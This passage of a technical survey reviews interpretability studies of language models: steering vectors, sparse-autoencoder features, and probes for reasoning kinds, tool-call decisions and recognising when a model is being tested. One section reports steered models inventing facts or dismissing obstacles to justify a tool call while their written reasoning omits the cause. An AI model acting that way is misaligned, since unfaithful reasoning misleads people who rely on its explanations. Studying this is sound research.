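The transfer results are the best evidence that the subspace captures more than names. Fang and colleagues used the subspace from PrOntoQA on exam questions with no invented creatures. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 51.8% to 56.2% on one part of LogiQA 2.0 and from 53.4% to 56.6% on ReClor, while its score on a common-sense test barely changed. Something useful carries over to other logic problems, though it could be a tendency to reach a conclusion or a skill at deduction.

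Training a model to share representations is a cleaner way to test whether the sharing itself helps. *AIProver* (2026) describes a model trained to represent a mathematical statement the same way internally whether it is written in English or in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A comparison model was trained on the same English-Lean pairs in the same order but without this objective, so any difference between the two models comes from the objective.

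### Features that differ between words and symbols

In Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, the pairs are similar but the choice is the opposite: the method keeps what differs. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a long list:

h ≈ b + α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + …

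Each vector z is a feature, α is its activation, and b is a constant. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the activations, so most activations are zero for any given state. Suppose the features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The state (3, 4) could be 3 of the first plus 4 of the second, for a total of 7, or 5 of the third. Training favours the third feature alone because the total is smaller. Researchers try to interpret each feature by looking at the text that activates it.

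For each of 100 mathematics problems, Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write one explanation in words without symbols and one with only calculations. They averaged each feature's activation over each explanation and ranked the features by the absolute difference between the two averages. If a feature for commas averages 6 in the words and 5.9 in the calculations, its difference is 0.1, so it ranks too low to keep. A feature for numerical expressions that averages 0.2 in the words and 4 in the calculations has a difference of 3.8 and ranks high.

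They then chose one high-ranking feature and added a multiple of its vector while the model solved problems. The ranking ignores the sign of the difference, so the feature can come from either the verbal or the symbolic side, and the method therefore doesn't steer from words towards symbols.

For models without an autoencoder, Li and colleagues worked directly with the difference dₚ between the average verbal state and the average symbolic state for each problem p. They looked for a unit vector u that maximises

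Σₚ (dₚᵀu)².

If two problems have differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1), the best u is (1, 0), which is also the direction of their average. The second-best is (0, 1), the direction in which the two differences vary. The best u can therefore be close to an ordinary difference-in-means vector. But Li and colleagues tried the top ten directions, and the sign of each is arbitrary, so their gains don't show that steering towards symbols helps.

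These are the accuracies before and after steering:

| Model and method | GSM8K (%) | MATH, levels 3–4 (%) | High-school maths, MMLU (%) | MathOAI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, autoencoder | 60.3 → 62.7 | 21.5 → 21.5 | 24.8 → 27.0 | 30.2 → 32.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, autoencoder | 88.0 → 90.7 | 51.1 → 50.6 | 51.1 → 52.2 | 60.2 → 62.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, autoencoder | 82.7 → 85.7 | 78.1 → 79.8 | 73.0 → 76.3 | 78.6 → 83.4 |
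| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, differences | 82.7 → 85.7 | 78.1 → 82.8 | 73.0 → 78.2 | 78.6 → 83.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, differences | 70.0 → 74.0 | 65.2 → 69.1 | 65.6 → 66.7 | 74.2 → 77.0 |

Most of the scores rose, but this evidence is weaker than the logic results. The GSM8K test had 300 questions, so a difference of three points is nine questions. Li and colleagues used those same questions to choose features and steering strengths, which favours the steered scores. The features came from 100 problems in MathOAI, which is also one of the test benchmarks. The main comparisons also don't include random directions.

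One of the published solutions shows that a correct answer can follow faulty reasoning. The question asks how many of 175 tennis balls a player failed to hit. Steered Llama-3.1-8B reached the correct answer, 110, then changed it to 118 and 109, and returned to 110 after several more faulty calculations. The unsteered model answered 85.

### Whether such features represent reasoning

GPT-4.1 was told to use as many words like "therefore", "however" and "wait" as possible in the verbal explanations, so a feature could rank highly just because it responds to those words.

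Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*. They studied features chosen by a similar method, which contrasted reasoning with ordinary web text. When they inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning, 45% to 90% of the features noticeably activated, depending on the model, layer and dataset. For 248 of the others, Gemini 3 Pro wrote counterexamples, including reasoning that failed to activate the feature and other text that did. None of the 248 met the standard for a genuine reasoning feature. The standard is strict, since a feature that tracks reasoning imperfectly would also fail.

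Sparsity itself may favour such surface cues. Suppose reasoning text always produces a value of 3 along one direction, for the word "wait", and values of 0.3 along 100 other directions that depend on the argument. The two parts have the same length, because √(100 × 0.3²) = 3. If the sparsity penalty subtracts 0.5 from every activation and sets anything smaller than 0.5 to zero, the cue keeps a value of 2.5 and all 100 values for the argument become zero. Ma and colleagues prove a general version of this result for an idealised autoencoder.

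They also steered Gemma-3-12B with three of the features. Accuracy on AIME problems stayed at 26.7% for one feature and fell to 20% and 10% for the others, and all three reduced accuracy on graduate-level science questions. Weaker steering might have reduced accuracy less. They steered at twice each feature's maximum activation, whereas Li and colleagues recommend at most half of the average difference measured in their own work.

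More fundamentally, autoencoders may not find the model's own features at all. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and were about as good for editing a model's behaviour. So a feature could have a convincing label and change the model's output but still be a poor guide to how the model works.

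### Removing a confound or replacing the state

Cleaning a difference vector might make it more useful. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) kept only the part of the vector that lies along directions where the target examples vary much more than the other classes do. To test this, they drew about 90% of the training examples from a single topic. The ordinary vector then pointed mostly towards that topic, with a cosine of 0.85, and its steering score fell by 46%. The cleaned vector had a cosine of 0.07, and its score fell by 12%.

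The same method could be tried on code and text, but it can remove only variation that the other classes share. If only the code examples varied much in length, the method would leave length in the vector as if it were a property of code.

Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, neither amplified a shared part nor added a difference. They paired arguments such as "All flowers need water" with abstract versions such as "All X need Y", and trained small networks to predict the abstract state from the worded one. Steering then blends the prediction ĥ into the original state:

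h' = (1 − α)h + αĥ.

Maraia and colleagues aimed to stop models from judging an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. They scored each model by multiplying its accuracy by one minus the gap in accuracy between arguments where logic and plausibility agree and those where they conflict. A model with 80% accuracy and a 30-point gap scores 56. Across six models, the average score in English rose from 58.1 to 97.0, compared with 72.0 for a chain-of-thought prompt.

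This is by far the largest gain here, but the small networks may be judging validity themselves. Their training pulled each prediction towards an abstract argument with the same correct label, valid or invalid, and away from one with the opposite label. This teaches the networks to recognise valid arguments, and the blend could then pass their classification to the model. The dataset has only 24 logical forms, and the train-test split balanced valid and invalid arguments without holding out any forms. Networks trained only in English also raised the average in six other widely used languages from 47.8 to 85.6, so they don't depend on English wording. Testing them on logical forms missing from their training would show whether they had learned more than which forms are valid.

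## The decision to call a tool, read before the model reasons

A model runs code by calling a tool, which is software outside the model, such as an interpreter, a calculator or a search engine. Many models open every call with the same special token, which makes tool calls easy to detect. Several teams have looked for the decision to call a tool in hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model writes any reasoning.

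Models asked to multiply two twelve-digit numbers can differ in whether they need a tool, whether they call one, and whether they set out their work like a program. These three properties can vary independently. A model can call a calculator for 20 + 20, which it could solve alone, or simulate a program line by line without calling anything. Researchers measure the need for a tool by testing the model without tools, and the decision to call one by recording whether the model makes the call. None of the tool-call experiments below measured whether the reasoning became code-like.

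### Predicting when a model will fail alone

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six Qwen3 and Llama models on 15 kinds of task, each at three levels of difficulty. The tools included a calculator, a document search, a meeting scheduler and a Python interpreter. For example, an easy question is about the capital of France, while a hard one is about an invented organisation that appears only in the search tool's documents.

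The researchers labelled a task as needing a tool for a given model if that model failed it without tools. They then trained a linear probe on 900 labelled tasks, using the model's hidden states from all layers at the last token of the prompt. On 2,250 new tasks, the probe's AUC was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the model. Probes on a single middle layer scored 0.84 to 0.92.

The paper's title claims more than this result shows. A probe could predict failure from the length of the numbers in a question, even if the model represented nothing about its own limits. Without tools, Qwen3-14B solved 78% of easy tasks, 58% of medium ones and 15% of hard ones, so a guess based on the difficulty level alone would have an AUC of about 0.78. The probe's AUC of 0.96 is well above that, but the probe could also recognise the kind of task. There are only 45 combinations of kind and level, and in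 some of them no model can succeed without the tool. Sun and colleagues acknowledge they haven't ruled out surface cues to difficulty.

The probe for Qwen3-4B, applied unchanged to six outside sets of factual questions, had an AUC of 0.68 to 0.80, compared with 0.95 on the paper's own tasks. Part of the signal therefore generalizes, but much of it is probably specific to those tasks.

### Steering with a sentence

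Models with tools often call them unnecessarily. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, although it could solve about three quarters of such tasks without them. Telling Qwen3-4B to use tools sparingly cut its calls by 77% but also lowered its accuracy by 18.5 points.

Sun and colleagues instead used the probe to choose how the model's answer begins. If the probe's estimate of the need for a tool is below a threshold, their software inserts "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it inserts "I need to use a tool for this question." The model continues from the inserted sentence and can still do the opposite. The method uses the hidden state only to choose which sentence to insert, so it is guidance rather than activation steering.

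With the threshold at 0.5, calls fell by 38% on average and accuracy by 1.7 points:

| Model | Probe AUC | Accuracy (%) | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.89 | 88.2 → 88.3 | 2,709 → 2,128 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.95 | 89.2 → 88.5 | 2,118 → 1,309 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.96 | 93.7 → 92.4 | 2,211 → 1,227 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.95 | 94.1 → 90.1 | 2,404 → 1,155 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | 79.5 → 69.7 | 3,708 → 2,381 |
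| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.94 | 83.1 → 88.3 | 4,377 → 2,871 |

The Llama results provide little evidence about the probe. Llama-3.3-70B made between 2,804 and 2,976 tool calls at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, with almost the same accuracy, so it hardly mattered which sentence the probe selected. Its improvement probably came from starting with a sentence, whichever one it was. Llama-3.1-8B lost about ten points even at a threshold of 0.1, where the software mostly instructed it to use a tool.

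The evidence from the Qwen models is better. For Qwen3-4B, the researchers also let other signals choose between the same two sentences. At about 0.76 calls per task, the probe's choices gave 90.4% accuracy. Asking the model whether it could manage without a tool gave 87.1%, and using its own probability of opening a call gave 85.6%. The hidden states therefore contained useful information that the model's normal decision didn't reflect.

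### Need and action

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, measured need more strictly, counting a model as needing a tool for a question if it failed at least once in ten attempts without one. On 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator available, between 26.5% and 54% of a model's decisions about whether to call it didn't match its need, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B needed the calculator but didn't call it on 30% of the problems, much as GPT-4o failed on mid-sized multiplications in 2024 because it didn't write code. Qwen3-8B mostly made the opposite error, calling the calculator on 38% of the problems although it could reliably solve them without it.

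Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a tool was needed and another to predict whether the model would call one. In late layers, at the last token of the prompt, the two probes' weights were nearly perpendicular. They argue that this explains why models fail to act on what their hidden states contain. But probes with perpendicular weights can still give related readings. For example, if two numbers in a hidden state are always equal, a probe that reads only the first and a probe that reads only the second have perpendicular weights but always agree.

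Overriding the model's decision gives stronger evidence of a gap. When the need probe decided whether Qwen3-8B called the calculator, mismatches on new arithmetic problems fell from 41.6% to 9.4%. Asking models whether they needed a tool worked much worse. Llama-3.1-8B said it didn't need a tool for any of 817 factual questions, although it failed at least once on 28% of them.

Cheng and colleagues also pushed hidden states along the call probe's direction in cases where the model had decided wrongly. This corrected 66% to 100% of the decisions, depending on the model, the dataset and the direction of the push, but the researchers already knew which way to push in each case.

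### Pushing the decision in a reasoning model

In the experiments described so far, models mostly answered or called a tool straight away. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied two models that write out reasoning before they act, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The tools were functions such as `get_current_weather`, and the questions came from two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. A probe at the last token of the prompt predicted whether the model would eventually call a tool, with an AUC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark and above 0.90 in the fourth.

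Predicting a tool call from the model's state before it reasons doesn't yet show that the model had decided. In BFCL, the questions that call for a tool come from one collection, and those where no available function fits come from another. A reader could usually predict the right action from the prompt, and a probe can do the same even if the model still needs to reason before choosing. Probes trained on states 5% of the way through the reasoning did worse than those trained on states at the end of the prompt. The researchers suggest that reasoning introduces uncertainty, but the information could also have remained at earlier tokens, where attention can still retrieve it.

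To test for a causal effect, they computed a difference-in-means vector at the end of the prompt from cases where the model called a tool and cases where it didn't. They added it to 100 new cases without a call and subtracted it from 100 with one, for each model and benchmark. These are the shares of decisions that flipped at the strongest setting:

| Decisions flipped (%) | Qwen3-4B, When2Call | Qwen3-4B, BFCL | GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL |
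|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the vector, with reasoning | 62 | 53 | 21 | 79 |
| Subtracting it, with reasoning | 49 | 26 | 11 | 58 |
| Adding it, reasoning off | 29 | 27 | – | – |
| Subtracting it, reasoning off | 18 | 20 | – | – |

As a control, Esakkiraja and colleagues used a similarly sized direction for "true" versus "false" from another task, and it flipped no decisions. This is good evidence that the content of the vector matters, though one unrelated direction is a narrower control than many random ones.

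The vector at its original strength would move the average no-call state to the average call state, but these results needed 12 times that strength, or 30 times for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL. The vector was also added while the model wrote its reasoning and could have affected every later token, so the flips don't show that a decision made before the reasoning determined the outcome. Qwen3-4B's greater sensitivity with reasoning on suggests that much of the effect came through the reasoning. Adding the vector only up to the end of the prompt would separate an effect on the earlier decision from an effect on the reasoning.

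### Reasons that fit the new decision

In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available function sets the volume. The unsteered model replies that it can't play songs. When the model is steered toward calling a tool, its reasoning mentions the same problem but concludes that it should set the volume to 100, and it calls the function. In another example, the model is steered away from tool calls. Its reasoning then treats the lack of a state after "Pleasanton" as a problem, and it requests more details instead of searching for a hair salon there.

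Steering also often made the reasoning longer. When adding the vector caused Qwen3-4B to make a call on When2Call, the average reasoning length grew from 420 to 735 tokens. When the model still didn't make a call, the length stayed at about 157 tokens. When the vector was subtracted and the model still made the call, the average length nonetheless grew from 208 to 477 tokens.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the steered and unsteered responses and sorted the changes into six categories. On When2Call, they agreed on the category of 58 of Qwen3-4B's flips towards a call. In 53 of these, the steered response invented facts, default values or user wishes to support the call. In the other five, it acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it. They also agreed on 27 flips away from a call, 18 of which involved hesitation and repeated checking.

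A model's written reasoning can thus justify an action without mentioning the edit that caused it. It is harder to say how often models rationalise like this without steering. The researchers added the vector where the model had declined to call a tool, often because no function fitted or some detail was missing. In those cases, any argument for a call would have to invent something or ignore an obstacle. The judges also knew which response was steered and in which direction, which may have made them more likely to find rationalisation. Giving the steered reasoning to an unsteered model would show whether the text alone is enough to produce the call.

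### A request to write or to discuss

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, pairs of prompts that differed by one verb, such as "write" or "discuss" a function. They kept the pairs in which only the "write" prompt led to a tool call, then averaged the differences between the paired states at layer 24 to get a vector. Adding this vector once, at the last token of the prompt, made the model open a call on every new "discuss" prompt. Subtracting it stopped the call on every new "write" prompt. In a separate control, random vectors of the same length started calls on 18.7% of "discuss" prompts and stopped 2.3% of calls on "write" prompts.

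This direction is more plausibly about calling tools than about code, although one request asks for code and the other for prose. The tool only saved a file and didn't run it, and the same direction also started and stopped calls to search the web, query a database and send an email. After the researchers adjusted the vector's length for each of these tools, it flipped every decision they tested.

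The vector seems to represent mainly a reason not to call a tool. With neutral verbs such as "handle", the average probability of opening a call was already 85%, and verbs like "discuss" reduced it to 0.4%. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) is consistent with this. In five models, adding a suppression vector reduced tool use, and removing the component along that vector from the hidden states raised tool use above its normal level.

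In long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools, Gong and colleagues induced calls in 70% of cases, compared with 0% for random vectors, and suppressed them in 37%, compared with 1.5%. They measured only whether the model opened a call, not whether it chose the right tool or completed the task.

### Calls that go to Python

Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of a code interpreter in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*. They gave five models a search tool, a calculator and Python, and computed a vector from the questions most and least likely to prompt a tool call. Adding this vector, multiplied by two, raised Qwen3-4B's call rate from 7% to 82%. Python received 90% of the calls on word-sorting and date questions, the calculator received 99% on arithmetic, and search received all of them on factual questions. Gemma-4-E4B and gpt-oss-20b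 rarely chose Python at any steering strength, and sent most of the word-sorting and date questions to search or the calculator.

Pushing a model towards calling a tool therefore pushes it towards code only if it also selects Python. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) studies that selection separately and finds that the state at the end of the prompt depends on the available tools as well as the request. When the researchers deleted the requested tool, Llama-3.1-8B named another one in 13 cases. The model's last-layer state after the deletion predicted the replacement in nine of those cases, compared with one for its state before the deletion.

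The paper on call rates reports a gain in accuracy only for search. On questions about obscure subjects, steering raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 29% to 56%, with about 1.1 searches per question. Python might not produce a similar gain, because an interpreter returns only what the model's program computes, while a search can supply a fact that the model lacks. Date Understanding was one of the paper's tasks suited to Python, yet in the 2024 comparison GPT-4o did better on it in text than in code.

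Models such as R1-Code-Interpreter can call Python after some reasoning or a failed program, so a reading taken at the end of the prompt may miss these later decisions. A direct test would be to give the model Python as its only tool, add the call vector on logic and optimisation problems, and compare its accuracy with that under a prompt asking for code. Repeating the test with the interpreter switched off would show whether the vector also changes how the model reasons.

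## Do probes find reasoning modes or task formats?

A probe for tool calls can score well just by detecting which collection a question came from, and probes for kinds of reasoning have the same problem. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues trained a probe that separated three kinds of reasoning perfectly, then argued that it had detected only the format of the tasks. They are right to warn about such probes, but their main test can't show that format was the only information available to the probe.

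### Three kinds of reasoning from three datasets

The three kinds were deduction (working out what must follow from given statements), induction (generalising from examples) and abduction (choosing the best explanation for some observations). Sahoo and colleagues took 250 questions of each kind from a different dataset:

| Kind of reasoning | Dataset | Answer options | Qwen3-14B's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
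| Deductive | LogiQA 2.0, logic questions about a passage | 4 | 73.2 |
| Inductive | ARC-Challenge, school science questions | 4 | 93.6 |
| Abductive | αNLI, explanations that link two observations | 2 | 91.2 |

A linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy on questions outside its training set. It used Qwen3-14B's hidden state at layer 32 of 40, taken at the last token of each prompt with the model's long reasoning mode switched off. A probe for the dataset also scored 100%, which was almost inevitable because the two probes had the same labels under different names. Every deductive question came from LogiQA, every inductive one from ARC and every abductive one from αNLI.

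The datasets differ in subject, vocabulary and layout, so a probe could separate them without any information about reasoning. A probe was still nearly perfect on the two four-option datasets, where the number of options couldn't help. The paper reports that the number of options alone gave 33.3% accuracy, no better than guessing. This is hard to explain, because labelling every two-option question abductive and every four-option question deductive would be right two thirds of the time.

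### Why the accuracy had to fall

Sahoo and colleagues then tried to remove format from the hidden states. They used regression to predict each state from the dataset name, the number of options and the length of the model's response, and subtracted the prediction. A new probe on what remained scored about 33.5%, roughly chance. They concluded that format explained the entire separation.

Including the dataset name in the regression removes information about reasoning along with the layout. Suppose the first number in a state represents the kind of reasoning and the second represents the layout. The average states might be (1, 5) for deductive questions, (2, 8) for inductive ones and (3, 2) for abductive ones. Given the dataset name, the regression's best prediction is that dataset's average state. Subtracting this prediction leaves an average of (0, 0) for all three groups, so the averages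 no longer distinguish the kinds of reasoning.

The probe can't recover from this. It was a logistic regression, and when equally large groups have identical averages, the best weights for such a probe are all zero. It then gives every question the same three probabilities. Accuracy would therefore fall to about chance whether the model had represented reasoning, layout or both. (Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which makes slightly cautious predictions, so it removed nearly all of the difference rather than exactly all of it.)

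They acknowledge that this step may have removed real signal, and suggest regressing out only the number of options and the response length. That would leave differences in subject and vocabulary uncorrected. When two variables always change together, only new data can separate them. The experiment shows that perfect probe accuracy in this design is not evidence of reasoning modes, though the model could still have them.

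Sahoo and colleagues also compared the model's written explanations with short descriptions of the three kinds of reasoning. The explanations were closest to the description of the intended kind 42.5% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. They took this as a sign that the model used a largely uniform strategy. With hundreds of explanations, a nine-point gap is too large to be luck, but it could reflect either real differences in reasoning or just the different subjects of the questions.

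### A small steering test

The steering result is separate evidence, because it doesn't depend on the regression. Sahoo and colleagues added the difference between two groups' average states while the model retried questions it had got wrong. It answered 40.0% of them correctly, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random vectors of the same length. The p-value counts the chosen vector along with the random ones:

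p = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 0.286.

This means that 5 of the 20 random vectors did at least as well as the chosen one.

The test could have detected only a large effect. It used at most 15 questions, so the lead over random vectors is about one question. With 20 random vectors, p can't fall below 1/21, or 0.048, even if the chosen vector beats them all. The accuracy score also doesn't show whether the model reasoned differently. Sahoo and colleagues report comparable shifts between kinds of reasoning for chosen and random vectors, but give no figures. These results all come from one model.

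*Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering with vectors for the same three kinds of reasoning improved performance. Each kind again had its own dataset, so the vectors have the same confound. The accuracy figures also exclude unfinished answers, so steering could raise them by changing which answers the model finishes.

### A direction between reasoning and memory

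Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared questions that need reasoning, such as (5 + 2) × 3, with questions that need memory, such as the capital of the USA. They computed a difference-in-means vector at the last token of the question. They then added it on reasoning benchmarks and subtracted it on memory benchmarks, after tuning the strength on separate questions. These are some of the accuracies before and after steering:

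| Base model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning (%) | GSM8K (%) | MGSM, multilingual maths (%) | MMLU-Pro, memory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 | 28.5 → 34.6 | 41.1 → 48.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 45.8 → 47.0 | 37.5 → 50.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 12.0 → 12.0 | 37.8 → 43.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 | 10.1 → 11.3 | 19.4 → 25.0 |

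With two more memory benchmarks included, accuracy rose in 22 of 24 cases and never fell. But Hong and colleagues report no random-direction control, and they limited answers to 200 tokens, so some of the gain could come from shorter or better-formatted answers.

The two sets of questions also differ in more than the need for reasoning. The reasoning set included arithmetic problems from GSM8K, while the memory set included factual questions and Chinese humanities exams. For MMLU-Pro, a broad collection of exam questions, GPT-4o gave each question a score from 0 to 1, and those above 0.5 counted as reasoning. Its instructions were to add 0.5 if a question contained numerical values. In one worked example, a legal question scored only 0.35 despite a note that it required multi-step reasoning. The vector may therefore partly represent the presence of numbers. In Llama-3-8B, a question's position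 along the vector had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's score, which would be expected whether the vector represents reasoning or the presence of numbers.

GSM-Symbolic contains GSM8K problems with their values changed. Steering models against the reasoning direction lowered accuracy more on these variants than on the originals. This difference is harder to attribute to numbers, because both sets are full of them. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised some of the originals and relied more on reasoning for the variants.

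In the two models checked, programming tasks fell near the border between the reasoning and memory questions, so the direction doesn't look like a code-text axis.

### The same questions under two prompts

In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) avoided differences between datasets by using the same questions with two prompts. One prompt asked for the answer without explanation, and the other asked for step-by-step reasoning. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that activated differently under the two prompts on 1,000 GSM8K training questions, then kept the features that raised accuracy when used for steering.

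The edit applied only to the first step of generation, after which the model continued normally. These are the results on GSM8K test questions:

| Accuracy (%) / average tokens | Direct prompt | Direct prompt, steered | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 / 17 | 73.3 / 83 | 79.3 / 234 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7 / 12 | 88.8 / 53 | 96.1 / 268 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9 / 14 | 60.6 / 357 | 59.7 / 400 |
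| Qwen3-4B | 34.5 / 32 | 60.0 / 141 | 61.1 / 421 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4 / 6 | 74.0 / 243 | 78.1 / 193 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2 / 5 | 70.9 / 101 | 92.7 / 181 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, a single feature produced the gain, while random features from the same layer averaged 26.1% over ten runs. Steering also raised the model's accuracy on a logical deduction task from 50.8% to 61.6%, though the chain-of-thought prompt reached 77.2%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, steering made little difference or lowered accuracy in the six models, and the chain-of-thought prompt mostly did worse than the direct one. Qwen3-4B's step-by-step answers on GPQA averaged 510 tokens with hardly any variation, so a length limit probably cut many of them off.

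Because the questions are identical, the feature can't come from a difference in subject, dataset or number of options. The paired proofs in English and symbols had the same advantage, but Hong and colleagues' contrast and the comparison of three reasoning datasets don't rule out such differences.

It is less clear what the feature represents. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B's most likely first tokens included "$" and "16", as expected before a bare answer. With steering, the most likely first token was "Let". A feature that only made the model begin with "Let" could produce much of the gain, because the model would then tend to continue with an explanation. Ma and colleagues warn that steering a feature for a cue word can have this effect even if the feature doesn't represent reasoning. Forcing the unsteered model to begin with "Let" would test this explanation.

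He and colleagues argue that the feature isn't tied to wording. They asked the model to restate each problem step by step, using words such as "First" and "Next" but doing no calculation, and this activated the feature less than the direct prompt did. This is evidence that the feature doesn't respond to step-by-step layout in general. But it could still respond to openings like "Let", since a restatement needn't begin that way.

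The feature's peak activation early in the answer also correlated only weakly with the type of prompt (0.14), and almost not at all with whether the answer was correct. So steering can work well with a feature that barely separates the two conditions.

A difference-in-means vector from the same two prompts was less reliable. It raised GSM8K accuracy to 68.4% in Llama-3.1-8B but only to 16.2% in Gemma-3-4B, and had essentially no effect in Qwen3-4B. The comparison favours the features, because He and colleagues selected them partly for their effect on accuracy. Still, it shows that a difference-in-means vector for code and text could fail even if another direction in the model worked.

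### Wording remains when the questions match

Prompts that contain the same questions can still differ in their instructions. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied probes for whether a model recognises that it is being tested. He put identical tasks inside six prompts that suggested a test and six that suggested ordinary use, then computed a difference-in-means vector for each of the 36 pairs of test and ordinary-use prompts.

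Two vectors from the same pair of prompts but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. With different pairs of prompts, the average was only 0.3749. A vector can therefore barely change across tasks and still depend heavily on the wording of the instructions. Researchers contrasting "write a Python program" with "explain in words" would need to repeat the comparison with many other phrasings and keep what the vectors share.

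### When format is part of the question

Whether format is a confound depends on what "code mode" means. If it means that the output contains code, a probe that detects upcoming code syntax has found the right property, and regressing out format would remove that property. The probe that separates comments from code is an example. If it means reasoning that is organised like a program, the probe should still work when the brackets and indentation are removed.

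Varying format and the property of interest independently can help separate their effects on a probe. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tried this with a probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states to distinguish benchmark questions from casual chat requests. The probe labelled 94.5% of the chat requests as tests after another model rewrote them as benchmark questions, and it missed every test question written in a conversational style.

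Training on all four combinations of purpose and format reduced the error on rewritten requests to 7.2%, and the probe then identified all the conversational tests. So a probe's reliance on format doesn't rule out a detectable difference in purpose. But the conversational tests and the chat requests came from different datasets, so the improved probe may partly rely on differences between the datasets.

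For code and text, the four groups would be search in code, search in prose, elimination in code and elimination in prose. The same design would separate method from notation. A probe trained on all four groups to detect search would have to respond to systematic search in prose and not to code that uses elimination. The groups would still need to match in topic, length and source.

### Readable but hard to steer

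Even a probe without confounds may give a poor steering vector. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared probing and steering directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The best probing and steering directions differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The best steering direction was closer to the difference in means than the best probing direction was.

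Probes can use information in directions that have little effect on later layers. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a large effect. Median accuracy at detecting concepts fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while the median improvement in steering ranged from 17% to 118%, depending on the model.

The gap is especially large in models that do part of their reasoning without words. Instead of choosing a token, such a model feeds a hidden state back in as its next input, and it switches to ordinary text after a few of these "continuous thoughts". Huang and Qi (2026), in *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning*, compared models that used five continuous thoughts with models that wrote their reasoning out. They tried to change the sentiment, political stance or truthfulness of the output:

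| Steering success (%) | Sentiment | Politics | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, written reasoning | 46.0 | 14.0 | 24.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, continuous thoughts | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, written reasoning | 33.0 | 25.0 | 56.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, continuous thoughts | 14.0 | 17.0 | 36.0 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, probes could detect the information in both kinds of reasoning, with AUCs between 0.842 and 1.000. Steering also moved the states as intended. In the politics test, the strongest steering moved them by 13.4 standard deviations in the continuous version and 11.9 in the written version.

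Huang and Qi then steered only the last step before the answer and measured the effect on the next token's probabilities. Depending on the task, the effect in Llama-3.1-8B was 27 to 70 times weaker with continuous thoughts than with written reasoning. They suggest that much of the steering's effect is lost when the model switches to language. With continuous thoughts, the predicted token probabilities changed abruptly at that point, while with written reasoning they changed about as much as between earlier steps.

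The written and continuous versions differed in their weights as well as in how they reasoned, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. It does show that even when a probe can detect a property almost perfectly, moving the state a long way along the corresponding direction can have almost no effect on the output.
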